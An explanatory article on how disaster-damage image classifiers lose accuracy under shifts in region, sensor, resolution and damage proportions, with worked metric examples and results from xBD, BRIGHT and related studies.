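# Why image classifiers for disasters lose accuracy in new regions, on new sensors and with new image sources

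## What a disaster classifier does and how its data can change

A disaster image classifier is a program that takes a picture of a place after an earthquake, storm, flood, landslide or fire and returns a label, such as "damaged building" or "smoke". The picture may come from a satellite, an aircraft, a fixed camera on a hilltop or a passer-by's phone. After a large disaster, an international agreement called the International Charter Space and Major Disasters quickly makes very detailed satellite images available. Relief agencies want classifiers to help turn these images into damage maps because time is short and people are slow to map damage by eye.

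Many of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which learn from human-labelled pictures of past disasters. Pictures of the next disaster come from another place and season, and often from another camera. When they differ from the old ones, accuracy tends to fall, sometimes so far that the classifier finds almost no damage. Researchers call the training data the source, and the new event, region or sensor the target.

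### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. A CNN slides filters over these grids. A filter is a small square of numbers, called weights, often 3 × 3. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, then adds up the products and a constant. A filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right detects vertical edges. Over an evenly lit roof, the left and right columns cancel and the products add up to zero. Where a dark roof of brightness 50 meets a pale street of brightness 200 on its right, the products add up to 3 × (200 − 50) = 450. The network then usually sets negative sums to zero and stores the results in a new grid, the activation map, which records where the pattern occurs and how strongly.

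One layer of the network applies many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps. *An Introduction to Convolutional Neural Networks* (O'Shea and Nash, 2015) describes the common version, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, leaving a quarter of the values. Stacking filter layers makes each value depend on a larger part of the image. After three layers of 3 × 3 filters, that part is 7 × 7 pixels. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), filters in early layers resemble edge detectors, while those in later layers look more like whole objects. The last layers combine the results into one score per class, typically scaled so that the scores sum to 1. If the score for "damaged" passes a threshold, the building gets that label.

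The network learns its filters from labelled images. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's scores are from the labels. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and each weight is then adjusted slightly in the direction that lowers it. This repeats over thousands of images. The filters don't have to detect damage itself, because any pattern that goes with the label in the training images lowers the loss just as well.

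Reusing one small filter across the whole image reduces the number of weights. For a 64 × 64 colour image, O'Shea and Nash calculate that a unit connected to every pixel needs 12,288 weights, while a 6 × 6 filter needs 108. Reusing the filter also means that a collapsed roof produces the same response wherever it appears in the image. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* notes that this consistency does not extend to changes in size or rotation. This matters when the camera changes, because a house ten metres wide spans 20 pixels at 50 centimetres per pixel but about 33 at 30 centimetres. Engineers partly compensate by randomly rotating, rescaling and recolouring the training images.

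Some newer damage models use transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn the relations among all of them. Transformers build in fewer assumptions about images than CNNs do and need more training data. They typically do worse than a CNN of similar size when trained on 1.3 million images, but match or outperform it when trained on 14 million or more. No disaster archive is that large, so developers usually pretrain transformers on a large general collection and then fine-tune them on disaster images, as they do with many CNNs for damage.

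### Photographs, buildings and pixels

The simplest task is to label a whole photograph. For example, a classifier may label a picture posted online according to whether it shows flood damage, or a frame from a hilltop camera according to whether it contains smoke.

Labelling one building at a time takes more preparation, because someone must first get the building's outline, from a map or a separate model, and crop a small image around it for the classifier. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, favour this approach because damage is a property of a building and outlines now exist for much of the world.

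The outline of a flood or landslide isn't known in advance, so the network labels each pixel, a task known as semantic segmentation. The first half of the network shrinks the image as described above, and the second half enlarges the maps until every pixel has its own scores. Segmentation also works for buildings. Benson and Ecker (2020), in *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection*, trained networks that compare satellite images taken before and after a disaster and assign each pixel to one of five classes: background, undamaged, minor damage, major damage or destroyed.

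Scores from different tasks are not directly comparable. For example, a warehouse and a garden shed count equally in a score based on buildings, but the warehouse may count a hundred times as much in one based on pixels.

### The scores

Suppose a classifier labels all 10,000 buildings in a town, of which 3,000 are damaged. It finds 80% of the damaged buildings and wrongly flags 5% of the intact ones. It therefore finds 2,400 damaged buildings and misses 600, and it wrongly flags 350 intact buildings and correctly labels the other 6,650 as intact.

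| | Model output: damaged | Model output: intact |
|---|---|---|
| Building is damaged | 2,400 true positives (TP) | 600 false negatives (FN) |
| Building is intact | 350 false positives (FP) | 6,650 true negatives (TN) |

Recall is the share of damaged buildings that the model finds, TP / (TP + FN), here 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of intact buildings that it flags as damaged, FP / (FP + TN), here 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged buildings that are damaged, TP / (TP + FP), here 2,400 / 2,750, or 0.87.

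F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and stays close to the lower of the two. In the table it is 0.83. For maps of floods or landslides, researchers often report intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true patches overlap divided by the area they cover together. In counts, IoU is TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is 0.72 here. IoU is always lower than F1 for the same map, except when both are 0 or 1, so an IoU of 0.72 in one study and an F1 of 0.83 in another can describe equally good results.

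### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the images and labels a model learned from and those it meets in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the formal version: any change in the joint probability distribution of inputs and labels. For building damage, Wang and colleagues write the images of an event as a mixture:

P(x) = π · P(x | damaged) + (1 − π) · P(x | undamaged)

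Here x is the image of one building and π is the share of buildings that are damaged. P(x | damaged) is the probability distribution of images of damaged buildings in that event, which is high for common appearances and low for rare ones. P(x | undamaged) is the corresponding distribution for intact buildings.

A change in π is a proportion shift. Suppose a hurricane damages 30% of the buildings in one coastal town but only 3% in the next, where the houses are of the same build. Because the buildings look the same, the classifier from the table still finds 80% of the damaged ones and still flags 5% of the intact ones. Among 10,000 buildings in the second town, it finds 240 of the 300 damaged ones and wrongly flags 485 of the 9,700 intact ones. Precision drops from 0.87 in the first town to 0.33 in the second, and F1 from 0.83 to 0.47, so a rescue team that follows the map finds an intact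 house at about two of every three flagged addresses. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, rises from 0.905 to 0.946, which is one reason to distrust it when damage is rare.

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, give the general rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

precision = recall · π / (recall · π + false-positive rate · (1 − π))

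Precision depends on π, but recall and the false-positive rate do not. The effect is easier to judge from the ratio of damaged to intact buildings, which *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) uses. The odds that a flagged building is damaged equal this ratio multiplied by recall over the false-positive rate, which here is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. With 3 damaged buildings for every 97 intact ones, the odds are about 1 to 2. To get back to a precision of 0.87 in the second town at the same recall, the model's false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.36%.

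Brabec and colleagues show that which of two models is better can also change with π. A more cautious classifier might find only 60% of damaged buildings but flag just 1% of intact ones. Its F1 would be 0.74 in the hard-hit town, compared with 0.83 for the other classifier, but 0.62 in the lightly hit town, compared with 0.47.

These towns are invented, but Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured the same effect in financial data in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. They ran one detector, which uses sudden price moves to identify economic announcements, on three sets of dates. Precision averaged 0.955 on the two sets where announcements made up 100% and 82% of the candidates. On the third, where they made up about 10%, precision was 0.183, close to the 0.177 predicted by the Bayes formula. That prediction used the recall measured on the third set, which a relief agency would not have on the first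 day. They also warn that even a bad detector has high precision where nearly every candidate is a true case. A test in a levelled town therefore gives very little information about false alarms in a town that is mostly standing.

Appearance shift is a change in one or both of the class distributions. A collapsed house with a tiled roof leaves scattered red fragments, while one with a metal roof may leave a single bent sheet. Floodwater can ruin a house but leave its roof whole, so it looks intact from above. Such changes in P(x | damaged) usually lower recall. The appearance of intact buildings can also change, for example when roofs are covered by snow or by blue tarpaulins left from an earlier storm, and this is likely to raise the false-positive rate.

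The difference between the two shifts matters because pure proportion shift can be corrected without any labels from the new event. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes the method. In the lightly hit town, the classifier flags 725 of 10,000 buildings, or 7.25%. If recall is still 0.80 and the false-positive rate is still 0.05, the true share π must satisfy 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.0725, so π is 3%. An analyst can then use π to correct each score. For a model trained at a 30% share, a score of 0.6 becomes about 0.10, if the original score was a sound probability.

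Appearance shift makes this calculation inaccurate. Suppose the new town is as badly hit as the old one, with 30% of buildings damaged, but unfamiliar roofs have cut recall to 0.40. The classifier flags 15.5% of buildings, and the same equation gives a damage share of 14%. The analyst cannot detect the error from the flagged share alone. Both shifts tend to occur together in real disasters, which is why Wang and colleagues treat them as a coupled problem.

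In label-definition shift, the images stay the same but the rule for labelling them changes. Wang and colleagues count minor damage, such as a dozen lost roof tiles, as undamaged, and label a building "damaged" only if it has major damage or is destroyed. An insurer might count both groups as damaged. If a town has 300 buildings with major damage or worse and another 500 with minor damage, a model that applies the stricter rule perfectly finds 300 of the insurer's 800 damaged buildings, for a recall of 0.375 and an F1 of 0.55. In the mixture formula, 500 buildings have moved from the undamaged term to the damaged one. Both terms change but their sum, P(x), does not, so inspecting the images cannot reveal the problem. Fixing it requires reading the labelling rules and often collecting new labels.

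The textbook Dive into Deep Learning calls a change in proportions "label shift" and a change in definitions "concept shift". Appearance shift overlaps with what it calls "covariate shift", in which the inputs change but the right label for any given image does not. The match is imperfect because the right label can depend on where the image was taken. A plain grey rectangle, for example, may be ash in one town and a flat concrete roof in another.

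### Random splits and splits by event

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle all the labelled images, train on most of them and score the model on the rest. With disaster images, the shuffle puts neighbouring pieces of the same satellite picture in both training and test sets, with the same roofs, sunlight and labelling rule. Apart from chance, π and both class distributions are then equal in the two sets, even if they differ in the next disaster. Benson and Ecker argue that in xBD, a collection of satellite images from nineteen disasters, images from one disaster probably resemble each other more than they resemble images from another, so a random split overstates how well a model will do on a new event. A model can even score well by learning an irrelevant pattern. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from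 a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because it had learned to recognise the single texture that the game used for every roadside.

A split by event removes this shared material. The tester keeps all images of one disaster out of training and scores the model only on those. The test images have their own damage share, buildings and light, and a shortcut that worked in the training towns helps only if it also holds in the new one. An in-distribution test scores the model on new images from familiar events, a held-out-event test scores it on an unfamiliar event, and the generalization gap is the first score minus the second. A model with an F1 of 0.80 on familiar events and 0.55 on a new one has a gap of 0.25. The tester chooses how unfamiliar the held-out event should be. When Wang and colleagues tested on the tornado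 that struck Joplin, Missouri, they also removed two other tornadoes from the training data, so that the model was trained on no tornado damage at all. For a volcanic eruption in Hawaii and a wildfire in California, they made the test easier by leaving other disasters of the same type in the training data.

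## Earthquake damage across cities, cameras and image resolutions

Classifiers trained on images of one earthquake often do badly on the next, even though damage such as fallen roofs and heaps of rubble is fairly easy to see from above. Building styles differ between cities, and the new images usually come from a different camera at a different height and angle, so it is hard to tell which change lowered accuracy.

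### Training in Haiti, testing in Mexico

When Xu, Lu and colleagues published *Building Damage Detection in Satellite Imagery Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), they knew of no earlier work that trained a damage model in one region and tested it in another. The team, from Google and the UN World Food Programme, compiled images of about 69,000 buildings from the 2010 Haiti earthquake, 4,400 from the 2017 Mexico earthquake and 2,300 from the 2018 Indonesia earthquake. Their CNN takes two 48-metre-wide crops of each building, one from before the earthquake and one from after. It runs the crops through separate filter layers, subtracts one set of activation maps from the other and turns the difference into a score.

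Analysts at UNOSAT, the United Nations' satellite centre, had marked the damaged buildings by eye but not the intact ones. To find intact buildings, Xu and colleagues ran a building detector on images of each city and kept the detections that the analysts had not marked as damaged. The detector's precision was 0.64, so a third or more of these "intact buildings" may not have been buildings.

The main score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen damaged building gets a higher score than a randomly chosen intact one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Like recall and the false-positive rate, AUC does not depend on the share of damaged buildings, so a fall in AUC points to a change in how the buildings look in the images or how they were labelled.

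| Training data | AUC in Mexico | AUC in Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Same earthquake | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Haiti only | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Both other earthquakes | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Both others and 10% of the local buildings | 0.76 | 0.80 |

For the test within one earthquake, the team divided each area into strips by longitude to avoid putting neighbouring buildings in both the training and test sets. The model trained only on Haiti had an accuracy of 0.60 in Mexico, lower than the 0.66 it would have had by labelling every building in the Mexican set intact.

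Adding Indonesian images to the Haitian training data enlarged it by only 3% but raised AUC in Mexico from 0.62 to 0.73. Xu and colleagues conclude that variety of regions matters, even when none of them is the target region. However, their Haitian images came from survey flights, while most of the others came from the WorldView satellites, so testing the Haiti-only model in Mexico changed both the city and the kind of camera. The Indonesian images may have helped mainly because they came from a satellite, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of regional variety.

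Local labels closed about half of the remaining gap. This took about 440 labelled buildings in Mexico and about 230 in Indonesia. A few analysts could plausibly label that many before the rest of the city is assessed.

### Satellites, aircraft and drones

Nex, Duarte and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Building Damage Detection with Deep Learning*, trained one network on satellite images of seven places, another on aerial images of nine and a third on drone images of ten. Most of the images show earthquake damage, from Italy, Haiti, Ecuador, Nepal, Indonesia, New Zealand and Taiwan. Some of the drone sites are in Germany and France. The networks classify small square patches, and a patch counts as damaged if rubble or debris covers more than 40% of it.

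For each platform, the team first trained and tested the network on a mix of patches from all places. They then left one place out of training and tested on it. Finally, they fine-tuned the network on some of that place's patches, usually 15% to 25%, and tested on the rest. To avoid overfitting, they froze the existing filters and trained only one added layer.

| Platform (F1 in the mixed test) | Place left out | F1 without local patches | F1 after fine-tuning |
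|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (0.87) | Port-au-Prince, Haiti | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| | Amatrice, Italy | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| | Kathmandu, Nepal | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| | Sukabumi, Indonesia | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Aircraft (0.90) | Amatrice, Italy | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | Port-au-Prince slums, Haiti | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| | Christchurch, New Zealand | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Drone (0.93) | Pescara del Tronto, Italy | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| | Kathmandu, Nepal | 0.62 | 0.73 |
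| | Taiwan | 0.83 | 0.92 |

On satellite images of Kathmandu, the network found only 15 of 130 damaged patches, a recall of 0.115, and wrongly flagged 14 intact ones. Fine-tuning doubled F1, but accuracy stayed at 0.54 and precision at about 0.51. The network flagged more patches without getting better at telling damaged from intact. The good score for Sukabumi was measured on only 73 patches, and on 49 after fine-tuning.

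Each platform's collection holds about as many damaged as intact patches, so proportion shift explains little of these losses. This balance also raises precision, which was 0.91 in Christchurch but would be about 0.32 at the same error rates if only one patch in twenty were damaged.

Nex and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the mix of training places, though they ran no experiment that changed the mix alone. The best evidence comes from Amatrice, where the network performed no worse when about half of the aerial training patches came from other Italian towns. In the satellite set, other Italian towns supplied only about 16% of the training patches, and recall in Amatrice was 0.47 instead of 0.89. The platform also differs between the two sets, so this comparison can't show how much the mix matters. The Port-au-Prince slums are a useful check because the training data included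 other aerial images of the same city from the same camera system. The score still fell to 0.79. Unfamiliar housing is a likely cause, although the slum images were also of poorer quality.

The team attributes Kathmandu's poor satellite result mainly to haze and an awkward viewing angle, and less to building style. But Kathmandu also had the lowest score of the three drone sites, and drones fly below most haze, so the buildings probably contributed more than the satellite test alone suggests.

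### What changes with the camera's position

The most obvious difference between platforms is the size of a pixel on the ground, which in this collection is 31 to 41 centimetres for satellites, 8 to 12 for aircraft and 1 to 6 for drones. Pixel size also shifts the appearance of images taken by different drones. A drone patch is always 120 pixels wide, so it covers 1.2 metres at the finest resolution and 7.2 metres at the coarsest, and may show anything from a few bricks to most of a collapsed room.

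Satellites usually photograph from almost straight above and record mainly roofs. If a ground floor gives way and the upper floors drop onto it, the roof may survive and the building may look intact. Nex and colleagues warn that vertical images can lead to a substantial underestimate of damage for this reason. Fine-tuning a classifier cannot recover wall damage that the images don't show, but aircraft and drones can also photograph at a slant, which shows cracked or missing façades.

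When a satellite photographs a building at an angle, the roof appears displaced from the base. On flat ground, the displacement is h × tan(θ), where h is the roof's height and θ is the angle between the line of sight and the vertical. For a building 10 metres tall viewed at 25 degrees, that is 4.7 metres, or 15 pixels at 31 centimetres each. A model that compares images from before and after an earthquake may therefore register a large change when only the viewing angle differs. The displacement also affects crops. Verschoor (2022), in *The impact of spatial resolution and satellite data type characteristics*, notes that annotators drew building outlines on the earlier image, so a crop from the later one can miss part of the building.

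Shadows change with the time of day and the season. A 10-metre building casts a 5.8-metre shadow when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon and a 17.3-metre shadow when it is at 30 degrees. A longer shadow can hide rubble or darken intact buildings nearby.

Aerial images can nevertheless help a satellite classifier. In *Satellite Image Classification Of Building Damages Using Airborne And Satellite Image Samples*, Duarte, Nex and colleagues (2018) tried to make up for the small number of labelled satellite images by adding aerial ones. They compared three networks trained on images from a mix of platforms with two trained only on satellite images. The best approach combined activation maps learned from aerial and satellite images, then refined them with satellite images alone. It improved satellite classification by nearly 4%, which is small compared with the losses at Amatrice and Kathmandu.

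Another way around the shortage is to train a model only on pictures of intact buildings, which exist for almost every city before any disaster. Tilon and colleagues did this in 2020, as cited in *AB2CD* (Nitsche, Mukkavilli and colleagues, 2023). They used a generative adversarial network, which learns to reproduce images of undamaged buildings. If it reproduces a new image poorly, the program flags the building as an anomaly.

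This method learns only the P(x | undamaged) term of the mixture formula, so it flags buildings that look unlike the intact ones it was trained on. An intact building with an unfamiliar roof or under a long shadow can cause a false alarm. The method may also miss a building with ruined walls beneath a sound roof. Training on intact buildings from the target city should reduce the false alarms, but it would not make the ruined walls visible.

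### How small the pixels must be

High-resolution images are expensive. Satellites such as Europe's Sentinel-2 provide free images and pass over often, but their pixels are 10 metres wide. A square house 10 metres wide has the same area as one pixel, and a hole 3 metres wide in its roof has less than a tenth of that area.

| Pixel size | Pixels across the house | Pixels on the roof | Pixels on the hole |
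|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 33 | 1,111 | 100 |
| 1 m | 10 | 100 | 9 |
| 3 m | 3.3 | 11 | 1 |

At a resolution of 3 metres per pixel, the hole is at best one pixel of a different colour, and a tree or a water tank could look the same.

Nitsche and colleagues used xBD, the collection of nineteen disasters, to test how a network trained on images with 0.5-metre pixels performs as the test images become coarser. The network could still locate buildings at 5 metres, with an F1 of 0.55. Telling damaged from intact buildings needed more detail, with F1 at 0.73 at 2 metres and almost zero beyond 4 metres. They put the limit for this task at 3 metres in their conclusion but at 2 metres in their results section. To separate minor damage, major damage and destruction, they recommend pixels of 1 metre or less.

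Performance fell much less with larger pixels in Verschoor's tests, done with the Netherlands Red Cross. They used a damage model called Caladrius on two hurricanes and two tsunamis from xBD, and trained it separately at each pixel size. When the model classified buildings only as damaged or undamaged, F1 averaged over the two classes was 0.83 at 0.5 metres, 0.78 at 2.5, 0.75 at 5 and 0.71 at 10.

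Part of the difference comes from the task, since Caladrius receives a crop around each known building, while the network in *AB2CD* must also find the buildings. Nitsche and colleagues trained their network on fine images and tested it on coarse ones, so their curve reflects both lost detail and a change in appearance. In further trials, Verschoor found that it was important to match the training images to the test images. A limit of 3 metres is therefore best read as applying to one model trained on fine images, and a model trained on coarse images may do better.

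The size of the improvement is uncertain because Verschoor split the buildings at random, so the same four disasters appeared in both training and test data. Even at 30 metres per pixel, the model beat chance, although a 10-metre house fills only a ninth of a pixel and a person can see no building in most of the crops. The model may have learned to recognise the disaster and guess its usual damage. Something similar happened at full resolution, where more than half of the training examples of minor damage came from Hurricane Matthew. The model labelled only 16% of Matthew's intact buildings correctly and called most of the others slightly damaged.

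In both studies, the images from before and after the earthquake did not need to have the same pixel size. In *AB2CD*, coarsening the earlier image had little effect on the choice between damaged and intact. An agency can therefore pair a sharp aerial image taken after the earthquake with whatever earlier satellite image it already has. But performance in grading the damage fell when either image became coarse.

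In an unfamiliar disaster, classifiers lose more accuracy in grading damage than in detecting it. When Nitsche and colleagues left whole xBD events out of training, F1 for damaged against intact buildings averaged 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the same type of network on familiar events. F1 for major damage fell from 0.77 to 0.51. They suspect that partial damage looks different in each disaster.

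They also tested the model on aerial images of the 2021 flood in Germany's Ahr Valley, reduced to xBD's resolution. F1 for damage was 0.25, and training on half of the valley's images raised it only to 0.27. The researchers draw no conclusion about the model from this test, because they cannot separate the effects of the new camera and region from those of the different label definitions. The Ahr Valley labels had no class for unaffected buildings, and the mildest was "possibly damaged". Annotators had also left some buildings out and labelled others in batches.

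### From optical images to radar

Clouds, smoke or darkness can leave a relief agency with no usable optical image for days. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) avoids this problem by sending out microwaves and recording their echoes. Brightness in a radar image depends on the shape, roughness and material of a surface, and the angle at which the beam hits it. The radar points sideways, so tall buildings hide what lies behind them. A grainy interference pattern called speckle also covers the image. Given these differences, there is little reason to expect filters learned from photographs to work on radar images.

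Verschoor tried radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites, but the model did no better than a random classifier. The images had 10-metre pixels and the set-up was not ideal, so Verschoor drew no conclusion about radar itself.

*BRIGHT* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses much sharper images, with pixels of 0.3 to 1 metre. It covers about 385,000 buildings in 14 disasters, including earthquakes in Haiti, Turkey, Morocco and Japan, and pairs an optical image from before each disaster with a radar image from after it. Five of the disasters also had good optical images from afterwards, so the team trained the same networks on each type. They scored the networks by mean intersection over union (IoU) across four classes: background, intact, damaged and destroyed. The best network, DamageFormer, reached 0.70 with optical images from after the event, 0.66 with radar and 0.71 with both. For destroyed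 buildings alone, IoU was 0.64 with optical images and 0.55 with radar. The radar scores come from networks trained on radar images and tested on events that were also in their training data. The shift would be much larger for a model trained only on optical images and then given radar.

Chen and colleagues tested seven networks on unfamiliar events by training them on 13 disasters and scoring them on a fourteenth, repeating this until each disaster had been held out once. Mean IoU averaged across the disasters was 0.48 to 0.52, depending on the network, when training included all events, and 0.34 to 0.39 when the scored event was held out. ChangeMamba, the best network on held-out events, fell from 0.51 to 0.39, with scores on single events ranging from 0.28 to 0.60.

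The drop may be worse than it looks, because background and intact buildings, which are easier to identify, make up half of the mean. On the pooled test set of familiar events, ChangeMamba had an IoU of 0.97 for background and 0.76 for intact buildings. A map with those two values and no correctly identified damage would still have a mean IoU of 0.43, which is higher than the network's average on new events.

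The networks detected earthquake damage poorly even when their training data included images of the same earthquake. None scored above 0.46 for the Haitian, Moroccan and Japanese earthquakes, and in Japan they missed large areas of collapse. The authors attribute this to the many different ways buildings fail in an earthquake. Destroyed buildings were easier to detect in radar after lava flows and wildfires because these change the surface over wide areas.

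Chen and colleagues compared the radar brightness of intact, damaged and destroyed buildings across events and found that the distributions differed markedly, even between two disasters of the same type. They suggest street layout, building materials and the angle of the radar beam as causes. The same brightness may therefore indicate rubble in one city and a standing house in another.

Labelling one pair of images from the new disaster for training, and another for checking, raised ChangeMamba's average from 0.39 to 0.43. Unsupervised domain adaptation, which uses images from the new disaster without labels, helped less. The team tested five such methods on DeepLabV3+, an older network that averaged 0.356 without adaptation. The best method raised the average to 0.363, while the worst lowered it to 0.332, an example of negative transfer, in which adaptation makes a model worse.

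Labels from the new event also help engineers choose which version of a network to use. Training produces a series of versions, and engineers normally keep the one that scores best on a validation set. After a new disaster, the only labelled images may come from earlier ones. Chen and colleagues found that the version chosen this way often did much worse on the new event than the best available version. One labelled pair of images from the new event narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

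## Nineteen disasters and the test on events the model has not seen

xBD, which some of the resolution tests above also used, became the standard benchmark for building damage after its release in 2019. Its official test set consists of new images from disasters that are also in the training set. When researchers instead held out whole disasters, networks still found the buildings but often misjudged the damage.

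### What xBD contains

For *xBD*, Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019) assembled 11,034 pairs of satellite images, each with one image from before a disaster and one from after. The 19 disasters include hurricanes, tornadoes, floods, tsunamis, wildfires, volcanic eruptions and an earthquake in Mexico City. The paper reports 850,736 building outlines. Its counts by damage level, including 14,011 unclassified buildings, add up to exactly half that number, so the total seems to include each building twice, once before the disaster and once after.

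Annotators outlined each building on the earlier image, then used the later one to grade its damage on a new four-level scale. The team wrote the scale with advice from NASA, the US emergency agency FEMA and two Californian agencies. Experts who checked a sample found 2% to 3% of the labels wrong and corrected them.

| Level | Signs of damage | Buildings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | None | 313,033 | 76% |
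| Minor damage | Partly burnt, roof parts missing, visible cracks, water around the building or lava nearby | 36,860 | 9% |
| Major damage | Part of a wall or roof collapsed, lava closing in, or water or mud around the building | 29,904 | 7% |
| Destroyed | Scorched, collapsed, partly or fully covered by water or mud, or gone | 31,560 | 8% |

Buildings with the same damage level can look very different. A house with missing roof tiles and an intact house standing in water can both have minor damage, so a model that learned the level from tornadoes may not recognise it in a flood. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that flood grades depend on a building's surroundings. The definitions of minor and major flood damage are also similar, since both involve water around the building.

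The mix of levels varies widely between disasters. Gerard, Borne-Pons and Sullivan (2024), in *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset*, plotted it for every event. Buildings damaged by wildfire are mostly destroyed, while floods mostly cause minor or major damage. Counts for 13 of the disasters by Valentijn, Margutti and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Hazard and Spatial Transferability of a CNN for Automated Building Damage Assessment*, give an idea of the range:

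| Disaster (% of buildings) | No damage | Minor | Major | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunda Strait tsunami | 98 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Palu tsunami | 83 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Nepal floods | 75 | 13 | 11 | 1 |
| Joplin tornado | 56 | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Hurricane Harvey | 50 | 12 | 36 | 2 |
| Hurricane Matthew | 19 | 52 | 16 | 12 |

A model trained on the other disasters therefore meets a large proportion shift in Hurricane Matthew, even compared with other hurricanes.

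Gupta and his team released xBD with a competition, xView2. They kept about 80% of the images for training and split the rest into a public test set and a secret one. Both test sets cover only the 11 disasters that the team collected first, and all 11 are also in the training set. The eight disasters they added later appear only in the training data.

### The xView2 score

The competition scored each map pixel by pixel with a weighted average:

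score = 0.3 × F1 for finding buildings + 0.7 × damage score

The damage score is the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for the four damage levels, 4 / (1/F1₀ + 1/F1₁ + 1/F1₂ + 1/F1₃), so it stays close to the lowest of the four. It covers only actual building pixels. The simple model released with xBD had F1 scores of 0.66, 0.14, 0.01 and 0.47 for the four levels. Their ordinary mean is 0.32, but the damage score was about 0.03. The model's overall score was higher, at 0.27, because it found buildings well, with an F1 of 0.80. The competition winner, a combination of 12 networks, reached an overall score of about 0.81.

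The formula makes the score very sensitive to proportion shift. If minor damage is rare in a new disaster, precision for that class drops for the reason given in the first section, and the class's low F1 can pull down the whole damage score. An overall score of 0.25 may come from a model that finds most buildings but is useless at grading their damage.

### Holding out whole disasters

xBD was released in two instalments, the first covering 11 disasters and the second covering eight more. Gupta and Shah (2020) trained their network, RescueNet, on the first 11 and tested it on the other eight (this Gupta is not the one who led the work on xBD). It scored 0.50 overall, compared with 0.66 on new images of the first 11 disasters.

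Benson and Ecker repeated the test with two more networks. They built the first, Two-stream ResNet50, from two copies of a widely used CNN. Like the network of Xu and colleagues, it subtracts activation maps, but it then enlarges the result into a damage map. The second, Dual-HRNet, had come fifth in the competition. It combines the activation maps from the two images at several stages and has separate outputs for finding buildings and grading damage. When trained on all the training data, the networks scored 0.77 and 0.78 on the official test.

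| Network, trained on 11 disasters | Overall, familiar disasters | Overall, new disasters | Buildings, familiar | Buildings, new | Damage, familiar | Damage, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RescueNet | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Two-stream ResNet50 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Dual-HRNet | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from grading damage. The ResNet50's overall score fell by about 0.02 because of its lower building score and by 0.28 because of its lower damage score.

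This split is harsh, because it leaves about 2,800 image pairs for training and uses 6,369 for testing. It also removes every tornado from the training data, since Joplin, Moore and Tuscaloosa all belong to the later group. Benson and Ecker therefore divided the eight later disasters into three groups and held out one group at a time:

- the Joplin tornado, the Pinery bushfire in Australia and the Sunda Strait tsunami
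- the Moore tornado and the 2017 wildfires in Portugal
- the Tuscaloosa tornado, the Lower Puna eruption in Hawaii and the Woolsey fire in California

With the additional training data, the ResNet50 averaged 0.60 on new disasters and 0.74 on familiar ones. Dual-HRNet averaged 0.67 and 0.73. The two tests hold out the same eight disasters, so the ResNet50's rise from 0.44 to 0.60 must come mainly from its training data. The number of training disasters grew from 11 to 16 or 17, and the number of image pairs more than doubled. Because both grew together, the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. None of the eight held-out disasters is a hurricane, earthquake or river flood, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy on new disasters of these types.

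Gerard and colleagues plotted the image locations and found that two of xBD's events, the "SoCal fire" and the "Woolsey fire", are the same fire, which burned near Los Angeles in November 2018. The SoCal images appear to belong to the original 11 disasters. If so, every network tested on the Woolsey fire as a held-out event had already trained on images of it, and accuracy may fall further on truly new disasters than it did in these tests.

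Gerard and colleagues made a new split that keeps neighbouring events together. They trained on 14 events and tested on five: the Tuscaloosa tornado, the Guatemala eruption, the Sunda Strait tsunami, the Santa Rosa wildfires and Hurricane Matthew. They compared one of the winner's networks with a much simpler version of it, which had scored only about 0.02 lower on the official test. For both, F1 fell by roughly 20% for minor damage and 50% for major damage, but by only a few percentage points for intact and destroyed buildings. Nitsche and colleagues also found the largest losses in the middle grades. The simpler network did no better, so the winner's elaborate tuning to the benchmark probably didn't cause the losses.

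The researchers suspected that the uneven mix of damage levels contributed to the loss of accuracy. They checked whether networks did worse on events whose mix differed more from that of the training data, and found no strong association. But with only five test events, they could reliably detect only a very strong one.

### How much an in-distribution score predicts

Benson and Ecker conclude that a network's score on familiar disasters does not predict its score on new ones. On the harsh split, their two networks' scores differed by 0.01 on familiar disasters and by 0.17 on new ones. With more training data, the ResNet50 scored 0.01 higher than the other network on familiar disasters but 0.07 lower on new ones.

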